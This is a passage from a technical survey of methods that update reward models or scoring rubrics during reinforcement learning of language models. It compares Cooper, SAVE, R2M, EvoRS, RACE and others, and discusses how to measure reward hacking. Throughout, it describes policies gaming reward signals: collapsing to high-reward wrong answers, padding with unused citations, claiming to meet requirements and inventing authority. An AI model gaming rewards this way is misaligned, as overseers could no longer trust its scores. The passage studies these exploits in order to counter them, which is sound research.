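| Cooper | 58.02% | 42.69% |

With the fixed reward model, the Qwen policy improved at first and then collapsed near step 120. Its training reward jumped to almost 1.0 while its accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark fell from 58% to below 52%, and by the final evaluation its accuracy was 29.7%. The overall result may be worse than the 38.91% average in the table, because the five published scores for this run average 29.2%.

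The KL penalty did little to prevent the collapse. Its coefficient was only 0.001, and the published pseudocode resets the reference policy at every iteration, so the penalty would limit how far the policy moved in each iteration but not how far it moved overall. A stronger penalty might have delayed the collapse.

### Why half a point matters

Cooper clearly beats a fixed VerifyRM, but it also needs Math-Verify, and a developer who has Math-Verify can train on its output directly. Cooper beats that approach by 0.54 points for Qwen and 0.50 for Llama, though for each policy Math-Verify alone did very slightly better on one of the five benchmarks. Each accuracy averages eight samples per problem, which reduces the noise in testing, but each setting was trained only once.

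Part of the gain comes from the finer scale of VerifyRM's scores. Rounding each score to 0 or 1, as a checker would give, lowered Cooper's average to 57.86%. Its MATH500 accuracy was then 57.15%, below the 57.55% from Math-Verify alone.

VerifyRM's accuracy would not have predicted these results. Before policy training, it judged 89.4% of VerifyBench's mathematics answers correctly, compared with 79.9% for Math-Verify, yet the fixed VerifyRM ruined the policy. A policy can earn reward from bad answers that VerifyRM overrates, but not from good answers that Math-Verify wrongly rejects. During Cooper's run, VerifyRM's accuracy stayed near 89.7%, varying by less than half a point. This suggests that the updates caused little forgetting, but it also means that benchmark accuracy barely distinguishes the exploited reward model from the one that worked.

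Cooper makes its negatives by damaging copies of the policy's correct solutions rather than collecting the policy's own mistakes, so an exploit that earns a score near 1.0 never enters the training data as a negative. The updates may still help indirectly, because the positive and its copy differ mainly in the final answer, and training on thousands of such pairs could make VerifyRM compare that answer with the reference more carefully. An exploit that works in some other way might survive. Problems on which no solution passes Math-Verify contribute no pairs, although the policy has the most to gain from an exploit on those problems.

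A natural test would be to replace the copies with high-scoring rollouts that both Math-Verify and a language-model judge reject. Without that test, Cooper provides good evidence for updating a reward model but little about mining hard negatives.

### SAVE's value anchor

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, do without an outside label source. Their method, SAVE, adds an output to the reward model that reads only the prompt and predicts the average score of the policy's responses. This prediction is the value anchor, $V(x)$. SAVE measures each response against it:

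$$a(x,y) = r_\theta(x,y) - V(x)$$

Responses at or above the anchor form the positive set, and those below it form the negative set. If either set is empty, SAVE skips the prompt when it updates the reward model.

A filter first removes ambiguous responses, those that score close to the anchor. It keeps a response only if $\sigma(|a|)$ is at least $\mu$, and $\mu$ falls steadily from 0.75 to 0.5 over the first half of training. At the start, a response must score at least 1.10 points above or below the anchor. A quarter of the way through training, 0.51 points is enough. From the halfway point on, the required distance is zero, so the filter keeps everything.

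With one positive response $y_+$ and one negative response $y_-$, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_+) - V(x)\big) - \log\sigma\big(V(x) - r_\theta(x,y_-)\big)$$

These are two Bradley-Terry comparisons in which the anchor replaces the other response. SAVE holds the anchor fixed while it updates the scores, then moves the anchor towards the group's new average. Finally, it trains the policy on the new scores.

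The anchor prevents some pointless comparisons. In one example from the paper, the task is to name the topic of a passage about early colour film. Two good answers, "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography", score 7.469 and 7.719. A method that pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest would train the reward model to widen this gap, with a gradient weight of 0.44. Both scores are above the anchor of 5.375, so SAVE puts both responses in the positive set. If they were the only positives, SAVE's loss would bring their scores slightly closer together.

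### How SAVE can reinforce an error

Suppose the anchor is 1.0 and the policy writes two answers to a question. The reward model gives 2.5 to the first, which is polished but wrong, and −0.5 to the second, which is clumsy but correct.

| Answer | Score | Distance from anchor | Set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, polished | 2.5 | 1.5 | Positive |
| Correct, clumsy | −0.5 | −1.5 | Negative |

Both answers pass the strictest filter, since $\sigma(1.5)$ is 0.82. The update raises the score of the wrong answer and lowers that of the correct one, each with a gradient weight of 0.18. With a correct label, the ordinary pairwise loss would have moved the scores in the opposite direction with a weight of 0.95. The policy then trains on the new scores and becomes more likely to give the wrong answer.

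The filter makes this problem worse in one respect, because it removes low-confidence cases but keeps the reward model's high-confidence mistakes, which are the hard negatives that a mining loop is supposed to correct. Self-labelling cannot detect that a high score was undeserved, but it can still help if most of the labels are right, because what the reward model learns from clear cases may carry over to less clear ones.

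### The minimax argument

Wang and colleagues argue that ordinary policy training supplies the reward model with informative data. They describe the loop as a minimax problem, in which the policy's updates make a quantity larger while the reward model's updates make it smaller:

$$\min_\eta \max_\theta\; \big[\,L(\eta,\theta) - \beta K(\theta)\,\big]$$

Here $L$ is SAVE's loss for a reward model with parameters $\eta$ on responses from a policy with parameters $\theta$, and $K$ is the policy's KL divergence from the reference. The policy trains to raise its score, so the argument holds only if raising the score also raises the expression in brackets.

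Let $S$ be the reward model's average squared error on the policy's responses, and let a prime mark the rate of change during an ordinary policy update. The proof assumes three conditions:

- $S' > 0$, so policy training leads to responses that the reward model scores less accurately.
- $L' \ge cS'$ for some positive $c$, so SAVE's loss rises with that error.
- $\beta K' < cS'$, so the KL penalty doesn't cancel the rise.

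It follows that $L' - \beta K' \ge cS' - \beta K' > 0$.

The algebra is correct, but the condition on the loss is doubtful because SAVE can't measure the error. Suppose the policy moves from a wrong answer that scores 1.5 above the anchor to another that scores 3 above it. The reward model's error grows, but the answer's contribution to the ranking loss falls from 0.20 to 0.05. The part of the loss that trains the anchor rises because the average score has moved away from the anchor's prediction, but it would rise just as much if the policy had really improved.

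Even when all three conditions hold, they imply only that the policy finds responses on which the loss is high, not that SAVE labels those responses correctly.

### SAVE's results

The experiments started with a 3-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork family and trained it alongside two different policies for 320 steps. The table gives its average accuracy on six reward-model benchmarks:

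| Training of the reward model | With Qwen2.5 3B | With Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0 | 76.0 |
| More training on existing preference data | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| Highest-scoring v lowest-scoring response | 76.0 | 76.1 |
| Group's average score as anchor | 69.0 | 68.6 |
| SAVE with a frozen policy | 76.4 | 76.5 |
| SAVE without the filter's schedule | 76.5 | 76.6 |
| SAVE | 76.7 | 77.3 |

The improvement from 76.0 to 77.3 is small, but it beats further training on already labeled preference data. The most striking result is that using the group's actual average as the anchor hurts performance. An average nearly always has scores on both sides, so it probably forces the reward model to contrast responses even when all of them are good. A learned anchor can fall below every score in the group, in which case SAVE skips the prompt.

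Freezing the policy lowers the score from 77.3 to 76.5, as expected from the minimax argument, but nearly two thirds of the drop comes from one benchmark, JudgeBench. The score is also 76.5 when the policy keeps training but GSPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm, replaces GRPO. The benefit of fresh responses from a changing policy is therefore hard to separate from ordinary variation.

Policies improved more noticeably. On Arena-Hard, where a language model judges responses to difficult instructions, the Qwen3 policy trained with the original reward model won 30.2% of comparisons. Training the policy and reward model together raised this to 33.5%, and training a fresh policy with the finished SAVE reward model gave 33.9%. However, the policy had won 31.9% before any reinforcement learning, so almost half of the fresh policy's 3.7-point gain only makes up for the drop caused by training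 with the original reward model.

The fresh policy also did better than the co-trained one on AlpacaEval 2, another test with a language-model judge, scoring 54.2% to 53.3% after a correction for length. This agrees with Wolf and colleagues' finding that restarting the policy works well. It also suggests that much of SAVE's benefit comes from the reward model it produces, which developers can then freeze. Co-training needed only modestly more time and memory, taking 29 hours instead of 26 and peaking at 62 gigabytes instead of 50, but producing the fresh policy requires another training run.

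### PRIME, R2M and EAPO

PRIME, introduced in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, 2025), gets a score for every token from labels on final answers alone. Its reward model is itself a language model, $\pi_\phi$, and the reward for a token $y_t$ is

$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $\beta$ is a scale factor. A token that $\pi_\phi$ makes twice as likely as the reference does earns $0.69\beta$. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains, PRIME scores the current rollouts this way at each iteration and combines the token rewards with the verified outcome. The same rollouts and outcomes then update $\pi_\phi$, so wrong answers from the current policy do serve as negatives.

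Frequent updates may be especially important for this kind of reward model. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) cites evidence that such rewards can generalise worse under distribution shift than an ordinary scoring layer, perhaps because they depend more on superficial wording. Cui reports an average improvement of 15.1% on reasoning benchmarks over the supervised fine-tuned model. That gain comes from reinforcement learning as a whole, so it doesn't show how much updating the reward model contributed.

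*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) points out that PRIME also needs outcomes that are either right or wrong. When Wang and colleagues applied PRIME to open-ended instructions, the Qwen3 policy's Arena-Hard score fell from 31.9% to 22.7%.

R2M adapts the reward model by giving it access to the policy's hidden states, the internal activations the policy computes as it processes a response. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) add a small layer that combines these activations with the reward model's own. After each policy update, they train this layer and the final scoring layer on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses in each group. They keep the rest of the reward model frozen and use no labels from outside sources.

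Their experiments include a useful control that updates the scoring layer without the policy's activations. These are the win rates, with a correction for length on the chat test:

| Reward model | Chat, Llama 3 8B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Scoring layer updated | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| R2M without training | 24.4% | 50.6% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

Training the reward model on its own labels helped slightly in chat but did considerable harm in summarisation. Adding the policy's activations helped in both, provided that the new layer was trained. In a further chat test, replacing the activations with random noise cut the win rate to 25.4%, so the extra parameters alone can't explain the gain. The retrained reward model agreed with 78.6% of held-out preference labels, up from 72.3% before retraining, which suggests that the activations carry information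 about quality. When Wang and colleagues tried R2M with Qwen3, however, it raised the chat win rate by only 0.3 points over GRPO with a fixed reward model.

Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) update the reward model less often in *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning*. Their method, EAPO, trains a policy to quote evidence from a long document before answering a question about it. A reward model rates the evidence from 1 to 5. This rating makes up 30% of the total reward, answer correctness 60%, and format 10%.

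Every 20 steps, EAPO retrains the reward model on recent rollouts where its rating agrees with the outcome, meaning a high rating with a right answer or a low rating with a wrong one. This excludes lucky guesses, but also highly rated evidence that led to a wrong answer, which is where hard negatives would be. Some caution is reasonable because the evidence may have been good and the reasoning bad, but the retraining mostly covers judgements the reward model already makes correctly.

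EAPO's reward model still improved, picking the best of six sets of evidence 69.0% of the time at the start and 74.0% after 60 steps. On a question-answering test, a policy trained with a fixed version of the reward model levelled off after step 50, while the policy trained with EAPO kept improving. The large weight on correct answers probably helped too, since it limits how much a policy can gain from evidence that the reward model overrates.

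### The same data, used in a different order

An updated reward model usually has more data than a fixed one. In *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed this advantage in an experiment with a robot arm. Their reward model uses recent camera images to estimate the probability that the robot will complete its task.

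The training target for the last moment of an attempt is the actual outcome, with partial credit for failures that resemble successes. The target for each earlier moment is the estimate that a slowly updated copy of the reward model gives for the next moment. This lets information about the outcome spread backwards through the attempt, but the copy can become out of date. In simulated tasks, refreshing it every 16 training steps gave the best overall results, and longer intervals generally made the estimates worse.

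On the real robot, the adaptive method ran for two rounds. Wu and colleagues collected 50 attempts from the initial policy, trained the reward model and then the policy, and repeated the process with 50 attempts from the improved policy. For the comparison, they trained a reward model once on all 100 attempts and then trained the initial policy against it. Both methods had the same total training budget. These are the successes in 50 trials of each task:

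| Policy | Carrot from a moving conveyor | Shuttlecock onto another |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 32 | 30 |
| Fixed reward model | 36 | 39 |
| Adapted, after round one | 35 | 38 |
| Adapted, after round two | 42 | 43 |

Across both tasks, the adapted policies succeeded in 85 of 100 trials and the fixed-reward policies in 75. The standard error of that 10-point difference is about 5.6 points, so chance could account for it. Most of the advantage came from trials with unfamiliar positions, angles and colours, where the adapted policies succeeded in 33 of 45 and the fixed-reward policies in 25. The experiment had only two rounds, so it is closer to an ordinary loop than to updating the reward model at every step.

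### Which choices the experiments isolate

Few of these comparisons change only one thing:

| Comparison | What else changed |
|---|---|
| Cooper v fixed VerifyRM | Cooper's reward model also received new labels from Math-Verify |
| SAVE v highest-lowest pairs | The filter and the number of responses used |
| SAVE with a training v a frozen policy | Nothing else by design |
| R2M v updating the scoring layer | R2M had an additional trainable layer |
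| EAPO v its fixed version | EAPO's reward model trained on verified outcomes |
| Adapted v fixed robot reward | The policy also trained in two stages instead of one |

R2M provides the clearest evidence that the information in an update matters. Its controls updated the reward model without the policy's activations, which sometimes made the policy much worse. A developer therefore shouldn't expect frequent updates to help unless they add information the reward model lacks, such as a checker's verdict.

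The evidence on timing is much weaker. Cooper, SAVE and R2M update the reward model at every step and EAPO updates it every 20 steps, but none of them compares different intervals using the same labels. They also don't compare overrated wrong responses with randomly chosen wrong responses from the same policy. An experiment could test both by fixing the checker's labelling budget, choosing negatives both ways, and retraining the reward model at every step, every 20 steps or in four rounds.

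## Can the loop revise written scoring criteria instead of model weights?

The loop can revise written criteria instead of model weights if the reward comes from a language model that checks each response against a rubric, which is a list of those criteria. When a bad response scores well, the loop can add a criterion that lowers its score and leave the judge model unchanged. The most direct evidence comes from EvoRS, a system whose policies showed slightly less reward hacking at the end of training than at the start. Other studies mainly report task scores, and two of the methods also change model weights.

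### From a mined failure to a new criterion

Each criterion in a rubric has a weight. The judge marks a criterion 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, combine the marks into a score:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, g_i(x,y)}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$ and $g_i$ is the judge's mark. A negative weight makes the criterion a penalty. Only positive weights count in the denominator, so the highest possible score is 1.

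As an invented example, suppose a prompt asks whether cycling to work lowers the risk of heart disease. The rubric gives 5 points for answering the question, 3 for explaining the evidence and 2 for citing sources. During training, the policy starts to end its answers with six real references that it never uses. Such an answer gets full marks, and so does one that relies on two studies and cites both. The padded answer is a hard negative, and the loop can try several criteria to catch it:

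| Added criterion | Weight | Score with unused sources | Score with used sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cites relevant sources | +4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Every cited source supports a specific claim | +4 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Lists a source that no claim draws on | −4 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The vague criterion changes nothing because the unused references are relevant. The last two criteria work only if the judge can apply them. A judge given the answer without the sources can't check whether a study supports a claim, so the policy could attach a reference to every sentence and pass.

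The scoring method matters as well as the wording of the criteria. In *EvoRS*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) scored 20 responses that showed signs of reward hacking, such as invented authority. The responses averaged 0.96 on a pass-or-fail checklist, 0.71 on a continuous scale, and 0.42 when scoring started from full marks and deducted points for flaws.

### Finding criteria by comparing responses

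Rezaei and colleagues look for missing criteria at every training step. They sample responses to each prompt from the current policy and from a control policy, which is either the initial policy or the one from the previous step. The language model o3-mini compares eight pairs of responses, lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and turns them into weighted criteria. After removing duplicates, the method adds about eight of these to the human-written rubric. The additions last for one step, and the search starts again from the original rubric when the prompt next comes up.

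One of their example questions is how to test for carbon dioxide. A rubric that checks only for limewater turning milky gives full marks to an answer with irrelevant chemistry at the end. Comparing that answer with a cleaner one makes the padding easy to notice.

Rezaei and colleagues also prove that leaving out criteria distorts the policy's gradient by at most an amount proportional to the missing criteria's total weight. This supports adding true criteria, but the proof assumes the judge scores responses correctly and doesn't cover the harm from adding a bad criterion.

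Their method improved a 7-billion-parameter policy's results by up to 8% over training on the original rubrics alone. The tests included public benchmarks and held-out prompts, which they scored without the new criteria. The scores measure task performance rather than how often the policy hacked the reward. The baseline also had no help from o3-mini, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of better criteria from the effect of a strong model's extra work.

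### Criteria from very good responses

Mining concentrates on bad responses, but a rubric also has to distinguish good responses from excellent ones. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why errors at the top of the score range matter far more than errors at the bottom. If the initial policy's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the KL penalty has strength $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy draws 63% of its responses from the top tenth of scores and less than 0.01% from the bottom tenth.

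The errors that Zhang and colleagues find nearly harmless are among bad responses that all still score low, so their finding is not a reason to avoid mining hard negatives.

To find criteria for the top of the scale, they had GPT-4.1 compare strong responses from other models and write down what distinguished them. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on the finished rubrics. These are its win rates against Qwen3 8B:

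| Source of the criteria | General | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| One pair of good responses | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| One pair of great responses | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
| Four pairs of great responses | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Four pairs of great responses from varied models | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

The two single-pair rows use the same number of comparisons, so the gain of 3 to 4 points between them comes from better responses rather than more judging. Going from one pair to four also adds comparisons. GPT-4.1 both wrote the criteria and judged the wins, which could inflate all the gains. However, the policy's score on HealthBench, a medical test with expert-written criteria, rose from 0.300 to 0.351 between the first row and the last. Zhang and colleagues report that better and more varied responses reduced overoptimisation in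 longer runs. They didn't revise the rubrics during policy training, so a mining loop would still have to add criteria for new exploits.

### EvoRS revises a graph of criteria

EvoRS can change the criteria, the way the judge scores them and the way the scores combine. It stores all three in a graph, in which some nodes score the response and others combine their results. One cycle goes like this:

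1. The policy trains for five updates against the current graph.
2. A designer model, GPT-5.4, reads recent rollouts and the score from each node, and looks for a failure.
3. The designer proposes several small revisions.
4. EvoRS scores the same recorded rollouts with the current graph and with each revised one.
5. It adopts the revision that best corrects the failure while preserving the scores of good responses and the differences between responses to the same prompt. If no revision helps, the graph stays the same.

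In a writing run, many high-scoring responses contained unfilled placeholders or word-count labels. At step 15, the designer added a penalty node and multiplied the main score by its output. Multiplying by a penalty has a much stronger effect than adding a criterion to an average. If ten criteria each score 0.8, an eleventh that scores 0 lowers the average only to 0.73, whereas a penalty factor of 0.4 lowers the score to 0.32. EvoRS later rejected a harsher penalty for padding because it shrank the differences between responses, and a penalty for mixed alphabets because it had lowered the scores of some ordinary technical writing.

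Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter policy for 120 steps on each task. Three language models judged quality, and a separate audit counted reward hacking per response in writing and per turn in role-play:

| Training reward | Writing quality | Writing hacks | Role-play quality | Role-play hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.9 | 7.7% | 60.9 | 6.1% |
| Fixed rubric for the whole task | 56.3 | 13.8% | 59.9 | 7.4% |
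| Fixed rubric for each prompt | 56.5 | 14.7% | 60.0 | 8.5% |
| Criteria added during training | 56.2 | 11.0% | 59.6 | 9.6% |
| Pairwise comparison with new criteria | 56.4 | 10.1% | 58.6 | 8.8% |
| EvoRS | 57.0 | 6.5% | 65.7 | 5.3% |
| EvoRS, revising criteria only | 56.6 | 6.0% | 61.2 | 6.5% |
| EvoRS's final graph, fixed from the start | 56.3 | 5.4% | 60.6 | 7.2% |

The role-play improvement is large. In writing, EvoRS won 502 comparisons against the fixed rubric for each prompt and lost 463, which is close to even. In the last row, using the final graph from the start produced even fewer writing hacks than revising it along the way, so the graph's content seems to have mattered more than its timing in writing. In role-play, continued revision did better on both measures.

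For writing, the audit counted invented authority, a response's claims to meet the requirements, and overuse of one visible feature such as length. Li and colleagues fixed these categories in advance using the untrained policy's outputs, and they say they hid them from the designer. But the designer's guidance named nearly the same three patterns. This weakens the audit, because the designer may have been looking for exactly what the audit counted. The audit might also have missed exploits that appeared only during training.

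Extra judging time can't explain the results. A training step took 802 seconds with EvoRS, including the designer's work, 511 with the fixed task rubric, and 1,037 with the pairwise method. The designer's ability is harder to rule out, because the two rival methods that adapt their criteria used a smaller model, Qwen3.5 27B, to do so. But the runs in the last two rows of the table also used GPT-5.4's revisions, and their role-play quality was close to the untrained policy's, so a strong model's criteria were evidently not enough by themselves.

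### RACE revises criteria when scores stop differing

In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) train the model that writes the rubrics. Their method, RACE, uses the same Qwen3 8B weights for both the policy and the rubric writer. A frozen judge with 1.7 billion parameters scores eight responses to each prompt. If all eight tie, the policy learns nothing from them.

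RACE tracks the share of prompts on which all the responses score high with little variation. When a running average of this share passes a threshold, initially 40%, RACE switches from policy training to rubric training. It switches back when the rubrics stop improving.

Rubric training uses prompts whose responses differed in content but hardly differed in score. RACE saves the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring response to each. A new rubric then earns

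$$\mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{m_{\text{new}}}{\max(|m_{\text{old}}|,\,0.05)},\,-1,\,1\right)$$

where $m_{\text{old}}$ and $m_{\text{new}}$ are the margins between the two responses under the old and new rubrics, and "clip" limits the result to the range from −1 to 1. Suppose the old rubric gave 0.82 and 0.78. A new rubric that gives 0.90 and 0.60 earns the maximum of 1, and one that reverses those scores earns −1. No outside label establishes which response is better. If the one that scored 0.78 was better, RACE rewards the rubric that makes the error worse, much as SAVE can reinforce its reward model's mistakes.

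After 500 policy updates, RACE averaged 73.0 on eight benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge. EvoLM, which alternates between policy and rubric training every 50 steps, averaged 71.3, and training with fixed rubrics from GPT-4.1 gave 71.0. RACE used 200 rubric updates and EvoLM used 500, so extra rubric updates can't explain RACE's lead. But RACE's average fell to 71.4 when Chen and colleagues either shortened the target length of the phases or lowered the share of prompts to exclude from policy training, nearly eliminating its lead over EvoLM. The comparison with fixed rubrics also doesn't isolate the effect of revising the rubrics, because rubric training changes the weights that the policy uses.

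The study measured how often responses received the same score, but it did not measure reward hacking. After 500 policy updates, all eight responses tied on 22% of RACE's prompts and 44% of EvoLM's, though the two sets of prompts were different. Wider score differences help only if the better response gets the higher score. Most of the benchmarks have checkable answers, so the policy couldn't improve its results just by earning higher scores from the judge, but it might still do so on open-ended requests.

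### ARCO writes criteria for each action

*ARCO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics to train agents that answer questions by searching through passages. The policy and a separate rubric model learn from the same rollouts. For each action, the rubric model writes three criteria, such as whether a search targets the right person, and scores the action on each from −1 to 1. The average score, $s_t$, is the reward for that action.

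The rubric model learns to make these rewards add up to the final outcome $R$, which is 1 for an exactly correct answer and 0 otherwise. It does so by minimising

$$\Big(\sum_t s_t - R\Big)^2$$

Suppose two searches and a final answer score 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, but the answer is wrong. The scores should add up to 0 but add up to 0.9, so the update lowers all three equally, even if both searches were good. The model can learn which actions contributed to the failure only from many rollouts, and it learned this better for final answers than for searches. The score for the final answer was higher in a successful attempt than in a failed one 82% to 87% of the time, compared with 58% to 65% for search scores.

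Most of ARCO's adaptation happens in the rubric model's weights. The gradient from the scores doesn't reach the written criteria directly, and a KL penalty keeps their wording close to what the model learned to write before reinforcement learning. Accuracy was highest with three criteria per action, and nine criteria still covered only about three distinct themes.

ARCO beat the best rival by 0.8 to 2.8 points in all six combinations of dataset and policy. Each test had 500 questions, which gives a standard error of about 2 points per score, so the consistency is more persuasive than any single gain. On one dataset, accuracy fell from 42.8% to 39.8% without written criteria and to 38.0% with three fixed ones, which suggests that tailoring criteria to each action helps. But Tian and colleagues never froze the rubric model while the policy trained, so their results don't show that updating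 it helped. They also measured only answer accuracy, not reward hacking.

### Reading, testing and undoing a revision

A developer can read a new criterion, score old responses with and without it, and delete it if it does harm. A developer can also test a retrained reward model and restore an earlier version, but can't remove a single lesson from its weights. Testing revisions seems worth the effort. When Li and colleagues made EvoRS adopt revisions even if none improved on the current graph, role-play quality fell from 65.7 to 63.9 and the hack rate rose from 5.3% to 8.0%, although writing hacks fell slightly.

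Deleting a criterion doesn't undo what the policy learned from it. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (Zong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recommends being able to restore verified states of the whole system, so a developer should save a copy of the policy with each version of the rubric.

Written criteria also help only with faults that someone can describe and the judge can detect. Readers may agree that one story is duller than another without being able to explain why, and a criterion against dullness doesn't tell the judge how to recognize it. Even a clear criterion depends on the judge's ability. With RACE's rubrics, the small judge averaged 49.2% on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, while GPT-5.4 averaged 65.7%.

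When the judge can't apply a written criterion reliably, the loop can still retrain a reward model on preference pairs, which need a correct label but no explanation of what is wrong with the rejected output. A developer could therefore try a written criterion first, test it on the mined failures, and use retraining only for the failures it misses.

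## Does mining reduce reward hacking, and how would one know?

Mining reduced reward hacking in several experiments. Cooper's updates to the reward model prevented a collapse that occurred with a fixed one, and policies trained on Adv-RM's repaired reward models stayed better than the starting policy for two to three times as many steps. However, some overoptimisation remained after four rounds of Wolf and colleagues' loop. When people or judge models supply the labels, a policy can learn to exploit their mistakes, and a developer who uses the same labels for evaluation won't notice.

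### Four ways to test a repaired reward model

After retraining a reward model on mined negatives, a developer can choose among four measurements:

| Measurement | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on a fixed benchmark | Minutes of computing | Errors on responses unlike those in the benchmark |
| Accuracy on the current policy's outputs | New labels each round | Errors at scores the policy hasn't reached yet |
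| Attack success | Up to that of a full training run | Errors that the attack can't find |
| Gold reward after policy training | A full training run and an independent judge | Errors that appear only with other policies, settings or longer runs |

The gold reward after training is the result that matters, so the three easier measurements are useful only if they predict it. Attack success is the hardest of them to interpret. A successful attack shows that an error exists, but the main policy may never reach that error, and an attack may fail only because the search was weak.

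### How well do benchmarks predict the trained policy?

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of them from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing would score 25%.

The first experiment tested 113 reward models with best-of-$n$ sampling. A fixed policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt from seven other tests, and each reward model selected the response it scored highest. The quality of the selected responses correlated at 0.87 with the reward models' benchmark scores.

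They then used 17 of the reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, with PPO. Before PPO, Tulu averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Policy's score after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine built from Tulu models, with matching prompts | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three deliberately poor ones built from Tulu | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Three built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |
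| Two built from Tulu, with different prompts | 65.6 to 66.7 | 57.0 to 58.5 |

The benchmark was useful for identifying very bad reward models but for little else. Among the nine ordinary Tulu reward models, benchmark scores spanned 19 points, but the resulting policies' scores differed by at most 1.2 points. The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores barely improved the policy. Excluding the three deliberately poor models, the correlation between benchmark score and policy score across the remaining 14 is about −0.7.

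Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct were both trained from the same base model, so even a reward model built from a fairly close relative of the policy gave poor training results. The gap remained when Malik and colleagues used a weaker KL penalty with these reward models. They advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model rather than download the finished model. For a mining loop, this means starting each new reward model from a model in the same family as the policy.

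Malik and colleagues report the score of the best checkpoint from each policy's training, which leaves out any later decline. A mined reward model could delay overoptimisation by thousands of steps without changing that score. The experiment therefore shows that benchmark scores hardly predict how good a policy can get, but it doesn't test whether they predict how long training can continue before the policy gets worse.

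When Malik and colleagues built the benchmark's factuality questions, they tried wrong responses from models answering normally and from models instructed to insert subtle errors. The natural errors were harder for reward models to detect. A developer who both trains and tests on edited negatives may therefore overestimate how well the reward model detects natural errors.

### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

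Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used human votes to compare policies trained with different reward models. They had nine leading reward models label the same 128,000 responses from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, then trained a copy of Llama on each set of labels with DPO. They put the nine resulting policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare anonymous models, and collected 12,190 votes.

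The best policy had a rating of 1,216, compared with 1,178 for the original Llama. Four of the nine policies rated slightly below the original, but within the margin of error. Two of those four were trained using Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B and Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which Adv-RM's search fooled in most attempts. This overlap hints at a link, but the training pairs were ordinary samples from Llama, so the policies had little chance to find the exploits that Adv-RM found.

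Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the ratings. The best predictor was accuracy on pairs that Chatbot Arena users had judged, with a correlation of 0.77. The correlation rose to 0.80 when Frick and colleagues scored each reward model mainly by its weakest categories of prompt, such as mathematics or coding, instead of its average. They suggest that a policy can exploit any area where the reward model is weak.

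This makes sense for reward hacking, and it would favour mining, which targets the reward model's weak points. But the evidence is thin. With only nine reward models, a correlation of 0.80 is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.96, and Frick and colleagues compared many measures before choosing this one. They also warn that DPO on a fixed set of responses gives a policy less room to overoptimise than PPO does.

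### Accuracy on the policy's own outputs

Training a reward model on the policy's outputs can lower its benchmark accuracy even when it makes the model more useful. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five reward models on different mixtures of response pairs from the initial policy, based on Pythia 2.8B, and from UltraFeedback, a public collection of responses from other models. A gold reward model labelled all the pairs.

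| Share of prompts with policy pairs | Accuracy on policy outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.438 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.616 |
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |

A developer who looked only at UltraFeedback accuracy would choose the first reward model, which is the least accurate on the responses it will score. Replacing half of the data gave most of the benefit on policy outputs and barely reduced accuracy elsewhere, while replacing all of it reduced accuracy elsewhere by 13 points. This is another reason to keep old preference data. The policy pairs were random samples, not hard negatives, so a mining loop might need a different mixture.

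The last column is the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to different responses from the policy. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but policy training also depends on how far apart they are. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

$$\big(\mathrm{Var}[\,r_\theta(x,y)\,]\big)^{-1/3}$$

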